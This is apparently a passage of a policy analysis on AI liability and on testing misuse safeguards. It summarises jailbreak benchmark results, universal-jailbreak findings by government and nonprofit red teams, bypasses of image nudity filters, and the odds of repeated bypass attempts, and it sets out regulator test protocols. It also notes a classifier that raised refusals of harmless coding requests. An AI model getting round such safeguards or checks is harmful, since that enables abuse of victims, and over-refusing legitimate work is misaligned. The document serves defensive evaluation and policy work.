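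The Trump administration also talks about liability, but as an alternative to new rules. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better. This is in tension with the administration's request that Congress stop states from penalising developers for misuse by third parties. The two positions are compatible only if developers are liable for what their models do unprompted and users are liable for the rest. Eastland also quotes Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, who considers it unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm.

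### Harms a provider can't predict or control

Critics of strict liability doubt that a provider can price the risk that strangers will misuse a model years after its release. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) argues that whether strict liability applies should depend on what kind of risk remains after precautions, who can reduce it and who can insure it. An AI financial adviser, for example, can't prevent a market crash, which would hit many customers at once and which no insurer could cover. A provider strictly liable for those losses would be guaranteeing investments it doesn't control.

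By this test, an image editor is a much better candidate for strict liability. Its provider can block nude edits and count attempts, and most victims are harmed separately, although a bypass posted online can harm many at once. A chatbot that polishes fraudsters' emails is a worse candidate, because the fraudulent requests look like honest ones. Supporters of strict liability can reply that victims are even less able than providers to predict or prevent the harm, and that a provider can adjust its prices as claims come in. This reply is persuasive for frequent, modest harms but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

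These differences are a good reason not to have one rule for all AI. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) rejects strict liability across the board, and *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) would choose among negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation depending on the application and the harm.

Providers might also withdraw services that are worth having. In the worked example, expansion earned the provider $4 million and cost victims $6 million. If customers also gained $5 million beyond what they paid, society would be $3 million better off, but a strictly liable provider still wouldn't expand. It could raise its prices to capture some of that benefit, though not if its customers could switch to a foreign or open-weight model whose developer nobody can sue.

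Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, worries that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage. He favours a federal moratorium on state AI rules, but Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, replies that this could leave a regulatory vacuum. The concern about small companies is still reasonable, and it explains why the Future of Life Institute's bill excludes startups and university researchers.

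Strict liability can also discourage safeguards if the law defines a defect badly. Suppose a court decides that a filter has malfunctioned whenever it lets through a nude the provider meant to block. A rival that never tried to block nudes has no filter to malfunction, so the more careful company is easier to sue. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, calls this a "perfection tax" and would ask instead whether the product was more dangerous than consumers expect. Consumers who were adequately warned wouldn't expect a perfect filter. But the colleague isn't a consumer of the app, and a warning to the man doesn't protect her. Liability for all harm, regardless of defects, avoids the perfection tax more simply, because the rival would also have to pay for the harm its pictures cause.

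Finally, some users would have caused the same harm without the provider. If $4 million of the remaining $6 million would have happened through other tools, the provider added only $2 million, yet strict liability might make it pay for everything. This objection is strong for a fraudster's email, since a court may find that better grammar made no difference. It is weaker for intimate images, because if every app could escape liability by pointing to the others, the colleague could sue none of them, even though one of them made her picture. Making all of them liable would also leave users fewer alternatives, though it wouldn't remove the open models that people have already downloaded.

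### Insurance, caps and a conditional safe harbour

A company can't pay more than it has. If a disaster causes $100 billion of harm and the developer has $10 billion, strict liability leaves at least $90 billion unpaid. The developer also has too little reason to prevent the disaster, because it loses the same $10 billion whether the harm is $10 billion or $100 billion.

Weil would deal with this partly through compulsory insurance. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a framework in which developers must carry more insurance as their models gain potentially dangerous capabilities. For risks that nobody can insure, Weil would add punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss). AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) presents the related idea of suing over disasters that were nearly catastrophic.

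Suppose a certain kind of failure causes $50 million of harm in 99 cases out of 100, and $100 billion in the other. The developer can pay only $10 billion, so it ignores a 1% chance of another $90 billion in harm, or $900 million per failure on average. Adding roughly $900 million in punitive damages to each of the smaller cases would make it account for that risk. But a court has to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. If it thinks the chance was 0.1% instead of 1%, the extra damages fall to about $90 million. And if the first failure is the catastrophic one, the punishment comes too late to prevent it.

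Insurance can make companies more or less careful. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that didn't fund the research, explains that a fully insured company has less reason to prevent harm. An insurer can counter this by making the company bear part of each loss, inspecting its safeguards and charging more if they are weak. In the worked example, an insurer would charge the strictly liable provider a little over $6 million a year. The provider would still gain from improving its filters if better performance lowered the premium. But insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply only superficially or hide information.

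Trout recommends a narrow insurance requirement for catastrophic risks. A specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers it covers, would serve the few largest companies. A developer couldn't meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout also finds that insurance works best where the law imposes liability regardless of fault or places it on one party, which is an argument for strict liability. Trout expects much less benefit for small risks, so such a requirement would do little about intimate images.

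A cap on damages would make insurance easier to buy, because the insurer would know the most it could lose. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act caps the total liability of nuclear plant operators, who must carry insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. But victims bear any loss above a cap unless the government pays. If a legislature capped an AI developer's liability at $20 billion, the victims of a $100 billion disaster would be $80 billion short.

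Arnold suggests another compromise for stolen or open-weight models, combining strict liability with a safe harbour that developers can apply for. In the worked example, this gives a provider a stronger incentive to add the second filter than a safe harbour alone does. Under negligence, the provider pays $5 million with the first filter, so it wouldn't spend another $4 million on the second just to qualify unless it feared that a court would misjudge its safeguards. Under strict liability, it pays $11 million, so it would spend $9 million on both filters if the safe harbour then freed it from damages.

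That wouldn't be a good bargain for society, because the second filter costs more than the harm it prevents, and victims would still bear $4 million. A legislature could instead require something more useful, such as repairs within two days or research into better filters. It could also require certified providers to pay into a compensation fund. If the provider paid $4 million a year into the fund instead of buying the second filter, victims would bear only $2 million of the remaining $6 million, and the provider would still pay $2 million less than under strict liability.

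## Whether safeguards withstand people who try to defeat them

A law that protects providers with working safeguards is useful only if safeguards can work against people who try to get past them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), on which more than 100 experts advised, concludes that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still relatively often. One project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Yet the report also calls filters on requests and outputs very effective at reducing misuse.

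Both findings can be true because test results depend heavily on who attacked, how long they had and what counted as success. For example, a filter that stops nearly everyone who tries for a minute may fail against everyone who tries for a day.

### Refusal training alone

Refusal training is usually the main barrier to misuse in an open-weight model that someone runs at home. *aiXamine* (2026), a set of automated safety tests, scored open-weight and commercial models out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks. It used both fixed attacks and attacks that adapted to the model's answers. Google's Gemini 3 scored about 95 against the fixed attacks but 20 against the adaptive ones. GPT-5's score fell from about 98 to 75, and Claude 4.5's from over 99 to 96. A provider that tests only against fixed attacks can therefore report a high score for a system that a persistent user will defeat.

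Two open-weight Qwen3.5 models scored 98 and 99 against the adaptive attacks in *aiXamine*, better than any commercial model tested, so refusal training alone can achieve a lot. But human experts are harder to stop than an automated test. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before and after release, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it needed about 20 minutes to break the safeguards of an open-weight model and five hours for a well-defended closed one. The institute and *aiXamine* tested different models, so their results don't contradict each other, but the 20-minute break is a reason not to rely on a benchmark score.

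*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) compared seven models, including two image generators. According to its project page, GPT-5.2 responded safely 97.24% of the time when attackers could use pictures as well as text, while Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL dropped to about 60% on one set of attacks. Commercial providers may also run filters around their models, so these figures don't isolate the effect of refusal training.

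### Classifiers and layered systems

The best evidence that extra layers help comes from the AI Security Institute's attempts to find universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on a wide range of harmful requests. The institute counted a method as successful if the forbidden information it extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given. By December 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

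But the effort needed to defeat safeguards had risen sharply. An expert using a publicly known weakness took 10 minutes to get one model to answer 98% of forbidden requests about biology. For another model, released six months later, an expert had to spend over seven hours developing a new attack, which worked on 89% of these requests. The institute links this increase to additional layers of safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, and expects a novice would need far longer.

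The 89% bypass rate describes how often the safeguards fail once somebody has found the method. The seven hours needed to find it are a better guide to how many people will. A court that heard only the percentage would conclude that the two models were almost equally unsafe, although the second took about 40 times as much expert work to defeat.

These gains don't extend to every kind of harm. When the institute attacked a single model, it needed five hours to get past the safeguards for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, attributes the improvement to effort and investment, not more capable models. The institute's data from a public attack competition support this, because models' general ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. A provider therefore can't expect its safeguards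 to improve just because its models do. It also has a weaker excuse for poor safeguards if its competitors have paid for good ones.

More recent tests suggest the strongest systems still differ greatly from the rest. In spring 2026, the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In another case, the team needed thousands of automated prompts to get an AI system to explain how to make a lethal mixture.

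The research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four leading models in July 2026, testing 1,000 random combinations of known attack techniques and another 500 guided by experts (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

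| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made attacks on the weaker systems far more successful. About 6% of the random combinations worked on Grok, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. Against Gemini, the share rose from under 2% to 46%. A test by people with little experience would have made both systems look much safer than they were.

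The zeros don't prove that Claude and GPT were secure. If three in every 1,000 random combinations worked, a tester who tried 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, the kind that did the most damage in *aiXamine*. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the dollar figures measure how hard it is to find an attack with FAR.AI's own tools, and an attack may not be for sale at that price.

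Even so, the comparison helps to decide what a provider could have done. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use. A victim could use such a result to argue that a safeguard fell short of the state of the art, which is part of the test under the EU ban. But the result would have to concern the same kind of harm that the victim suffered. Before releasing Grok 4.5, xAI eliminated the biological jailbreaks that experts had found in Grok 4.3, yet the newer model had at least as many jailbreaks in the other four areas.

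### The narrow bypass of Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 also shows why the definition of a failure matters. Before the model's release on 9 June 2026, Anthropic, government bodies and private testers attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. The order reportedly followed a warning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

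The bypass was narrow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the bypass led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Less capable models could do the same. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse harmless coding requests more often.

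Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass minor, although US government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Fable 5's safeguards were bypassed within three days despite thousands of hours of testing, so they would be inadequate under a standard that allowed no successful bypasses. Anthropic argues that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance, and expects that somebody will eventually find universal jailbreaks. If so, a rule that protected only unbreakable systems would protect no provider. Considering how much a bypass exposed and how quickly the provider repaired it would distinguish Fable 5 from a system that anyone could break for $58.

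### Filters on image generators

The evidence on image filters is thinner than that on weapons and hacking, and some widely used image tools fail even when no one tries to defeat them. In July 2026 the campaign group AI Forensics tested the nine most-used image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven made a fake nude in response to a basic request (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The nudifier sites that Mantzarlis described are no better.

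Large providers can do much better, at least in their own tests. In one, OpenAI's system let through 0.52% of prompts for forbidden sexual images. But outsiders keep finding prompts that such tests don't include. In June 2026 the British security company Mindgard said it had made an earlier version of ChatGPT produce sexualised and violent images. OpenAI added safeguards, but the researchers said they then found other ways around them, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, 2026) reports that in October researchers got past the nudity filters of both OpenAI and Google and suggested that newer models were more vulnerable.

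Demonstrations like these show that a bypass exists, but not how often an ordinary user would find one. They still matter under the EU ban because providers must correct reported misuse. Blocking only the reported wording may not be enough if users can easily find another that works.

Image safeguards do not necessarily improve with time. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated a spring test in which they had asked six image generators for election disinformation. They found that only one company had made real safety improvements by October.

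Public comparisons may eventually fill the gap. On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. But the first version leaves out non-consensual sexual imagery, according to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026). A regulator enforcing the EU ban can't use it to compare providers on the harm the ban covers.

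### What a low bypass rate means over many tries

Suppose that 3% of attempts get past a filter, which is close to GPT-5.2's failure rate in *A Safety Report*. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97ⁿ. A user would have about a 50% chance of success after 23 attempts and a 78% chance after 50.

| Bypass rate per try | 4 tries | 23 tries | 50 tries |
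|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 11% | 22% |
| 3% | 11% | 50% | 78% |
| 10% | 34% | 91% | 99% |

Small improvements in a filter can greatly reduce a persistent user's chance of getting past it. Cutting the success rate per try from 3% to 0.5% lowers the chance of at least one success in 50 tries from 78% to 22%. A provider that reports only the rate per try doesn't reveal how well its service withstands repeated attempts.

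Real attempts aren't independent, which can make the true chance of success lower or higher. If a filter always gives the same answer to the same words, repeating a blocked request 50 times doesn't improve a user's chances. Most people also lack the patience for 50 attempts. If 10,000 people each tried once at a 3% success rate, about 300 would succeed. Four independent attempts each would raise that to nearly 1,150, but many people would probably give up after the first refusal.

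A skilled user learns from each refusal, so the twentieth try may be much more likely to work than the first. This is probably one reason adaptive attacks did so much better than fixed ones against Gemini 3. An average success rate of 3% can also include a few wordings that work almost every time. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 wordings always succeed and the rest never do. The first person may need dozens of tries to find one that works, but everybody who copies it succeeds immediately. The 3% average is therefore a poor measure of the risk once that wording is public. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compares a universal jailbreak to a reusable key for this reason.

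Account suspension limits the number of tries. If a provider closes an account after five refusals, a user with a 3% chance per try has only a 14% chance of succeeding before the ban. But if he can open five accounts, he gets 25 tries and his chance rises to 53%. Suspension therefore works much better if a new account requires something hard to replace, such as a verified identity, than if it requires only an email address. It doesn't stop someone who already has a method that works, because he gets no refusals.

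A strict limit also catches innocent people. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of lawful edits, a photographer who makes 500 edits a year will get about five refusals. A provider that closed every account at five would ban many of its best customers, so it has to consider how close together the refusals came and whether the requests were similar.

Monitoring has drawbacks. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customers' data so that it can find and stop successful attacks on Fable 5. Bengio and colleagues note that banning suspicious users can hinder useful safety research, and that some misuse is hard to detect even with monitoring.

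Finally, a user who can't defeat one system's safeguards can try another system. The AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can still delay dangerous uses while society prepares for them, because weaker systems can't yet provide the same help. That argument is strong for advanced cyberattacks but weak for fake nudes, which people can already make with cheap tools.

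### Harms that a filter can recognise

Filters work best when the output itself reveals the harm and few lawful requests resemble harmful ones. The AI Security Institute suggests this may be why some kinds of misuse are easier to defend against than others. Few people need detailed help with a biological weapon for a lawful purpose, so a provider can block such requests without losing many customers.

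In a general photo editor, an output classifier can recognise a naked body, and the provider can block all nude edits of real people without disappointing many lawful users. It seems reasonable to expect a low bypass rate for this harm, even when people reword their requests.

A small change in the harm makes the filter much less useful. *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that when The Guardian tested several chatbots with simulated portraits, the chatbots removed women's hijabs but refused some requests to remove dresses. A picture of a woman with uncovered hair looks ordinary. It is degrading only because of who she is and what she would have wanted, which the output doesn't show. A provider could refuse to remove any religious clothing, but it couldn't list every edit that would humiliate somebody.

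Computer code is harder still. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests for Fable 5 into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk uses that also have a lawful purpose, such as breaking into a system to test its security
- low-risk uses that mostly help defenders, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find
- benign uses, such as fixing known flaws and debugging

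Anthropic's classifiers aim to block everything in the first two categories and a large share of the third. A security tester may need exactly the same code as a criminal, but has the system owner's permission. Anthropic expects to keep blocking the high-risk work until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. This suggests that checking the user may be a better solution than checking the request.

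Filters have the least evidence of misuse when the request is for fraud. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover scams that involve no malware or other hacking, although separate classifiers may catch some of them. A fraudster who wants an email about new bank details, or the code for an ordinary payment page, doesn't need a jailbreak. Testers can't calculate a meaningful bypass rate either, because a filter should block the email for a fraudster but allow the same email for an accountant.

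## How a regulator could test safeguards

An image editor is a good product for a regulator to test, because its filter should always block nude images of people who did not consent to them.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers: stating what their safeguards must achieve, describing them, gathering evidence that they work, planning regular reassessments, and deciding whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute recommends that outsiders gather the evidence or at least check it. A regulator could follow the same steps but should make the final decision itself, because a developer that sets its own pass mark can choose one it already meets.

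### A protocol for an image editor

The tester begins by turning a rule for users into a requirement for the system. In the institute's example, a ban on using a model for malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. For a photo editor under the EU ban, a failure could be any realistic picture that exposes more of an identifiable person's intimate parts than the uploaded photograph did. The ban exempts cartoonish pictures and edits that only change the background of an existing nude, so a tester who counted those as failures would overstate how often the app fails. The tester also needs to write a rule for unclear cases, such as a body visible through wet fabric, before seeing any results. Otherwise the graders could adjust the definition afterward to make a provider pass or fail.

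Next, the tester decides how skilled the attackers are, how long they have and what help they may use. A test could have three levels:

| Attacker | Time | Permitted help |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 15 minutes | None |
| Persistent user | 3 hours | Online forums, chatbots and several accounts |
| Specialist | 3 days | The same, plus custom attack software |

The testers may not alter the model, because the ban covers only pictures that people can get without significant technical modification. Any provider should expect beginners and persistent users to attempt misuse. The specialist's result shows what everyone else could do if a specialist published the method.

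The people playing these parts must be at least as capable as the users they represent, and they must want to succeed, because testers who are bored or have a conflict of interest make a weak filter look strong. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) recommends hiring contractors with a record of evading safeguards and paying them a bonus when they succeed. It also recommends excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer and dropping contractors who do much worse than the others.

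The regulator's testers send every provider the same secret set of requests, so that the results can be compared. They also adapt their requests after each refusal to find weaknesses that the set missed. The set has to stay secret because a provider could train its filter to block those exact requests. Providers can still record the requests during a test, so the regulator should replace part of the set after each round. It should also use accounts that look ordinary, because an image service could apply a stricter filter to an account it recognised as the regulator's, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleaner during it.

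Two people should then grade each picture without knowing which app made it, and a third should settle disagreements. Software can sort the pictures first, but a classifier similar to the app's own may miss the same nudes. Information is harder to grade than pictures because a partly correct answer about a weapon may still help. Clymer and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same model without safeguards. Their testers don't know the right answer in advance and can submit only one attempt every five minutes, so they can't find it by guessing.

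The tester also sends lawful requests, such as swimwear advertisements, virtual clothing try-ons, medical illustrations and background changes. An app that refused every photograph of a person would have a bypass rate of zero, but nobody could use it to edit portraits. The regulator should measure bypasses and false positives on the same version of the app, with the two kinds of request mixed. Otherwise, a provider could run a strict filter during one test and a lenient one during the other.

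A test result applies only to the version the regulator tested. A new model or filter needs a full retest, and a small random sample of tests every month would catch changes the provider didn't announce.

Finally, the regulator measures how quickly the provider repairs a bypass. It reports the bypass through the provider's public channel, as a researcher or victim would, and records how long it keeps working. It should try variations as well as the original wording. Clymer and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which the developer edits a known jailbreak into several versions and gives each to a different tester. But outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have backed programmes that pay people for such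 reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose an app blocks all 300 forbidden requests in a test. If its true bypass rate is *p* and the requests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The regulator can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the bypass rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. At a rate just under 1%, a million attempts would produce almost 10,000 nude pictures.

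A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of tests.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the bypass rate, with 95% confidence | Successes in a million attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Safeguard failures during testing raise the upper limit on the estimated failure rate. If three of 300 requests get past the safeguards, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6%. A provider that reports only the observed rate leaves out the higher figure.

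The calculation also assumes that each request is an independent test. Suppose the tester combined 30 wordings with 10 photographs each, for 300 requests. If the filter reacts only to the wording, those requests amount to 30 tests, and a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. The best source of realistic requests would be a random sample of what the service's users have typed, which only the provider has.

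For adaptive attacks, where each attempt depends on the earlier ones, the regulator can instead count how many attackers succeed within the time limit and how long they take. These tests usually involve few attackers. If ten specialists all fail, the regulator can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of similar specialists would succeed. That is weak evidence for a service with millions of users, even though hiring ten specialists for three days each would be expensive.

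Small tests are also unfair to good providers. Suppose the law requires a bypass rate below 1%, and the regulator passes only apps with no failures in 300 requests. An app with a true rate of 0.5%, half the legal limit, would pass only 22% of the time. With 3,000 requests and up to 20 permitted failures, it would pass about 92% of the time, while an app at exactly 1% would pass less than 4% of the time. The larger test is usually worth running because software can send 3,000 requests cheaply.

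### From evasion effort to expected harm

A regulator can't tell from a bypass rate how much harm to expect. Clymer and colleagues try to work that out with a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. Other industries already use safety cases, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) notes that some AI developers and outside researchers have begun to explore similar documents.

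In the example, an AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get the assistant to answer them. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading the safeguards.

Account bans complicate the measurement, because a banned red-teamer can't look for further weaknesses. The developer leaves the account open and adds the time a banned user would need to get a new one. A separate team measures that time by trying to get new accounts past the provider's identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team can't use. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the period of the test.

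The next step turns effort into harm. The expected yearly harm is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people keep trying. Safeguards don't change what the novice has to learn, but they make it take longer. If the novice needs *r* answers and can use *Q* of them a day, the work takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them, where *E*(*r*) is the evasion time from the red team's curves. The developer calculates the harm with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the harm that would happen with no assistant at all.

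In an invented example, novices make 50 attempts a year, and each success causes $100 million of damage. A novice needs 200 answers and can use 10 a day, so the work takes 20 days. Only novices who finish can succeed, and each of them has a 10% chance. The red team finds that the safeguards add 40 days. Experts estimate that half of the novices would persist for 20 days but only 4% would persist for 60 days.

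| | Attempts that last long enough | Expected successes a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant without safeguards | 25 | 2.5 | $250 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2 | 0.2 | $20 million |

If novices would cause $10 million of harm a year with no assistant, the safeguarded assistant adds $10 million. A developer with a threshold of $15 million could release it. But if 10% of novices, rather than 4%, would persist for 60 days, the expected harm is $50 million, the assistant adds $40 million, and the developer must not release it. The red team's results are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on an expert's guess about how many novices would persist, and there is very little data on people who want to cause a disaster.

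Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make each of them cautious. For example, they treat attempts as independent, but a jailbreak posted online helps every novice at once. They also fix the number of attempts, although news of a jailbreak might attract more people, and they assume that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Cautious values reduce the danger of missing a real risk, but if every value is very cautious, the developer will keep raising false alarms.

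The developer also promises to correct a dangerous situation within one month, which Clymer and colleagues describe as an arbitrary period. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak completely defeats the safeguards, so one month is fast enough. That result depends on their example values, under which misuse attempts are slow.

The man in the opening case needs one picture and perhaps a minute to do harm. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast harms as an open problem. A regulator of image apps could still use the evasion curves. If 100,000 people a year try to make a nude of someone they know, and 2% of them would persist for the half hour the red team needed, the regulator should expect about 2,000 victims a year, or more if each person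 makes pictures of several people. The regulator shouldn't give the provider a month to fix its safeguards.

### Permission to run the tests

A tester can lawfully try to make a nude picture of an adult volunteer who has agreed to it. The tester ticks the app's consent box without offering any proof, as the man in the opening case would. If the app makes the picture, its consent check doesn't work, even though the volunteer did consent.

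That solution isn't available for testing safeguards against AI-generated child abuse images, because creating or possessing them is already a crime in Britain, as the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms. A tester who finds that a filter fails may therefore have committed an offence by generating the image. This risk gives careful companies a reason to test less and independent researchers a reason not to test at all.

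The European Union's regulation deals with part of this problem. Its ban on systems that generate child abuse material doesn't apply where national law provides a "without right" defence, meaning it recognises a legitimate reason for handling the material. Under Recital 13, legitimate reasons include red-teaming and evaluation to check whether a system complies with the ban. But a recital can't create the defence, which has to exist in national law. A company with testers in Germany, Ireland and Poland would have to check the law in all three countries.

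Britain has chosen a licensing scheme. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence when they investigate whether a technology could produce prohibited material. The government can attach conditions, make it a criminal offence to break them, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation. The original plan covered only child abuse material, but ministers later added extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, as Hanson (2025) sets out in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. The scheme can therefore protect someone who tests whether an app will make a nude image of an adult from a clothed photo.

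Ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as testers, according to the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The power to create the scheme took effect on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations and authorise particular testers. Some campaigners wanted the government to go further, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Section 111 permits tests but does not require them, so a developer that suspects its filter is poor can choose not to apply.

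Without permission to create illegal material, a tester can check only the safeguards that run before an image is generated. For instance, the provider could set up a copy of its service that stops after the input classifier and reports whether it would have generated an image. This test leaves out the output classifier, so a provider might fail because of requests that its full system would have caught.

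### Access to the system and powers to enforce

An outsider can see whether an app returns a nude, but often can't tell what the app checked first. Mantzarlis had this problem with the ten nudifier sites, because a test with an invented face can't show how a site treats a real one. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full visibility into how nudifiers process uploaded pictures or a legally protected way to test them with real photographs people have donated.

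The EU's AI Office has the powers for the first option. It can order a provider to give it access to a system, explain how the system works, and keep any data needed for an assessment. Its officials can inspect a company remotely or enter its premises in the EU, and they can copy records and question staff. The Office can also appoint outside experts, who could run the red-teaming. It can use these powers on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before opening a formal investigation. Subject to privacy law, it could use the provider's logs to build its test set from real user requests.

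A company that refuses to cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, that is up to €500,000 a day. The office must share its preliminary findings with a company before deciding that the company broke the rules, and it must publish the decision. Published decisions would help other providers most if they described the test and the failure rate.

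The office can recover its costs from a company that broke the rules, but someone else has to pay for tests that providers pass. The regulation calls for "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, and gives no figure for money or staff.

The office generally has no authority over nudifiers that run on another company's model. Mantzarlis found that at least two of the sites sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Unless Alibaba also runs those sites, national authorities are responsible for them.

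Those authorities are the least prepared part of the system. EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because countries had been slow to set up their authorities. They didn't postpone the ban on intimate material for as long, and members of the European Parliament warned that three countries weren't ready to enforce it. As a result, some of the weakest regulators supervise sites that sell nudity, while the best-equipped one supervises the large companies that already filter.

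A national authority can ask the AI Office to examine an app that the office supervises, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Inspections are also of little use against a site with no premises in the EU. An authority might have more success approaching the companies that such sites depend on, although the ban applies only to providers and deployers. Mantzarlis names Cloudflare and Google among these companies.

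### Four kinds of pass mark

Once a regulator has reliable results, it still has to decide which results are good enough.

| Pass mark | Example | How a provider could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | At most 0.1% of test requests succeed | Learn the test requests, or refuse nearly everything |
| Minimum effort | A persistent user needs at least three hours | Slow the service down |
| Parity | The app does as well as the best available system | Choose a flattering comparison |
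| Duty to repair | The provider closes a reported bypass within two days | Block only the reported wording, or make reporting difficult |

A fixed rate is the easiest to understand and enforce. Safety law already uses one for child-resistant packaging, which panels of children test by trying to open it. But the rate means little unless the test includes the right requests. The hypothetical weak-filter provider would do well in a test that left out reworded requests. A fixed rate also doesn't account for how many forbidden requests an app receives.

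Measuring the minimum effort an attack takes matches how people behave more closely, because most people give up. It also fits how red-teamers work. A provider could cheat by making each picture take five minutes to generate, which would lengthen an attack without making it harder. The regulator should therefore count only the time the attacker spends working. And because anyone can copy a published attack, a provider should have to pass the test again with every published method available to the testers.

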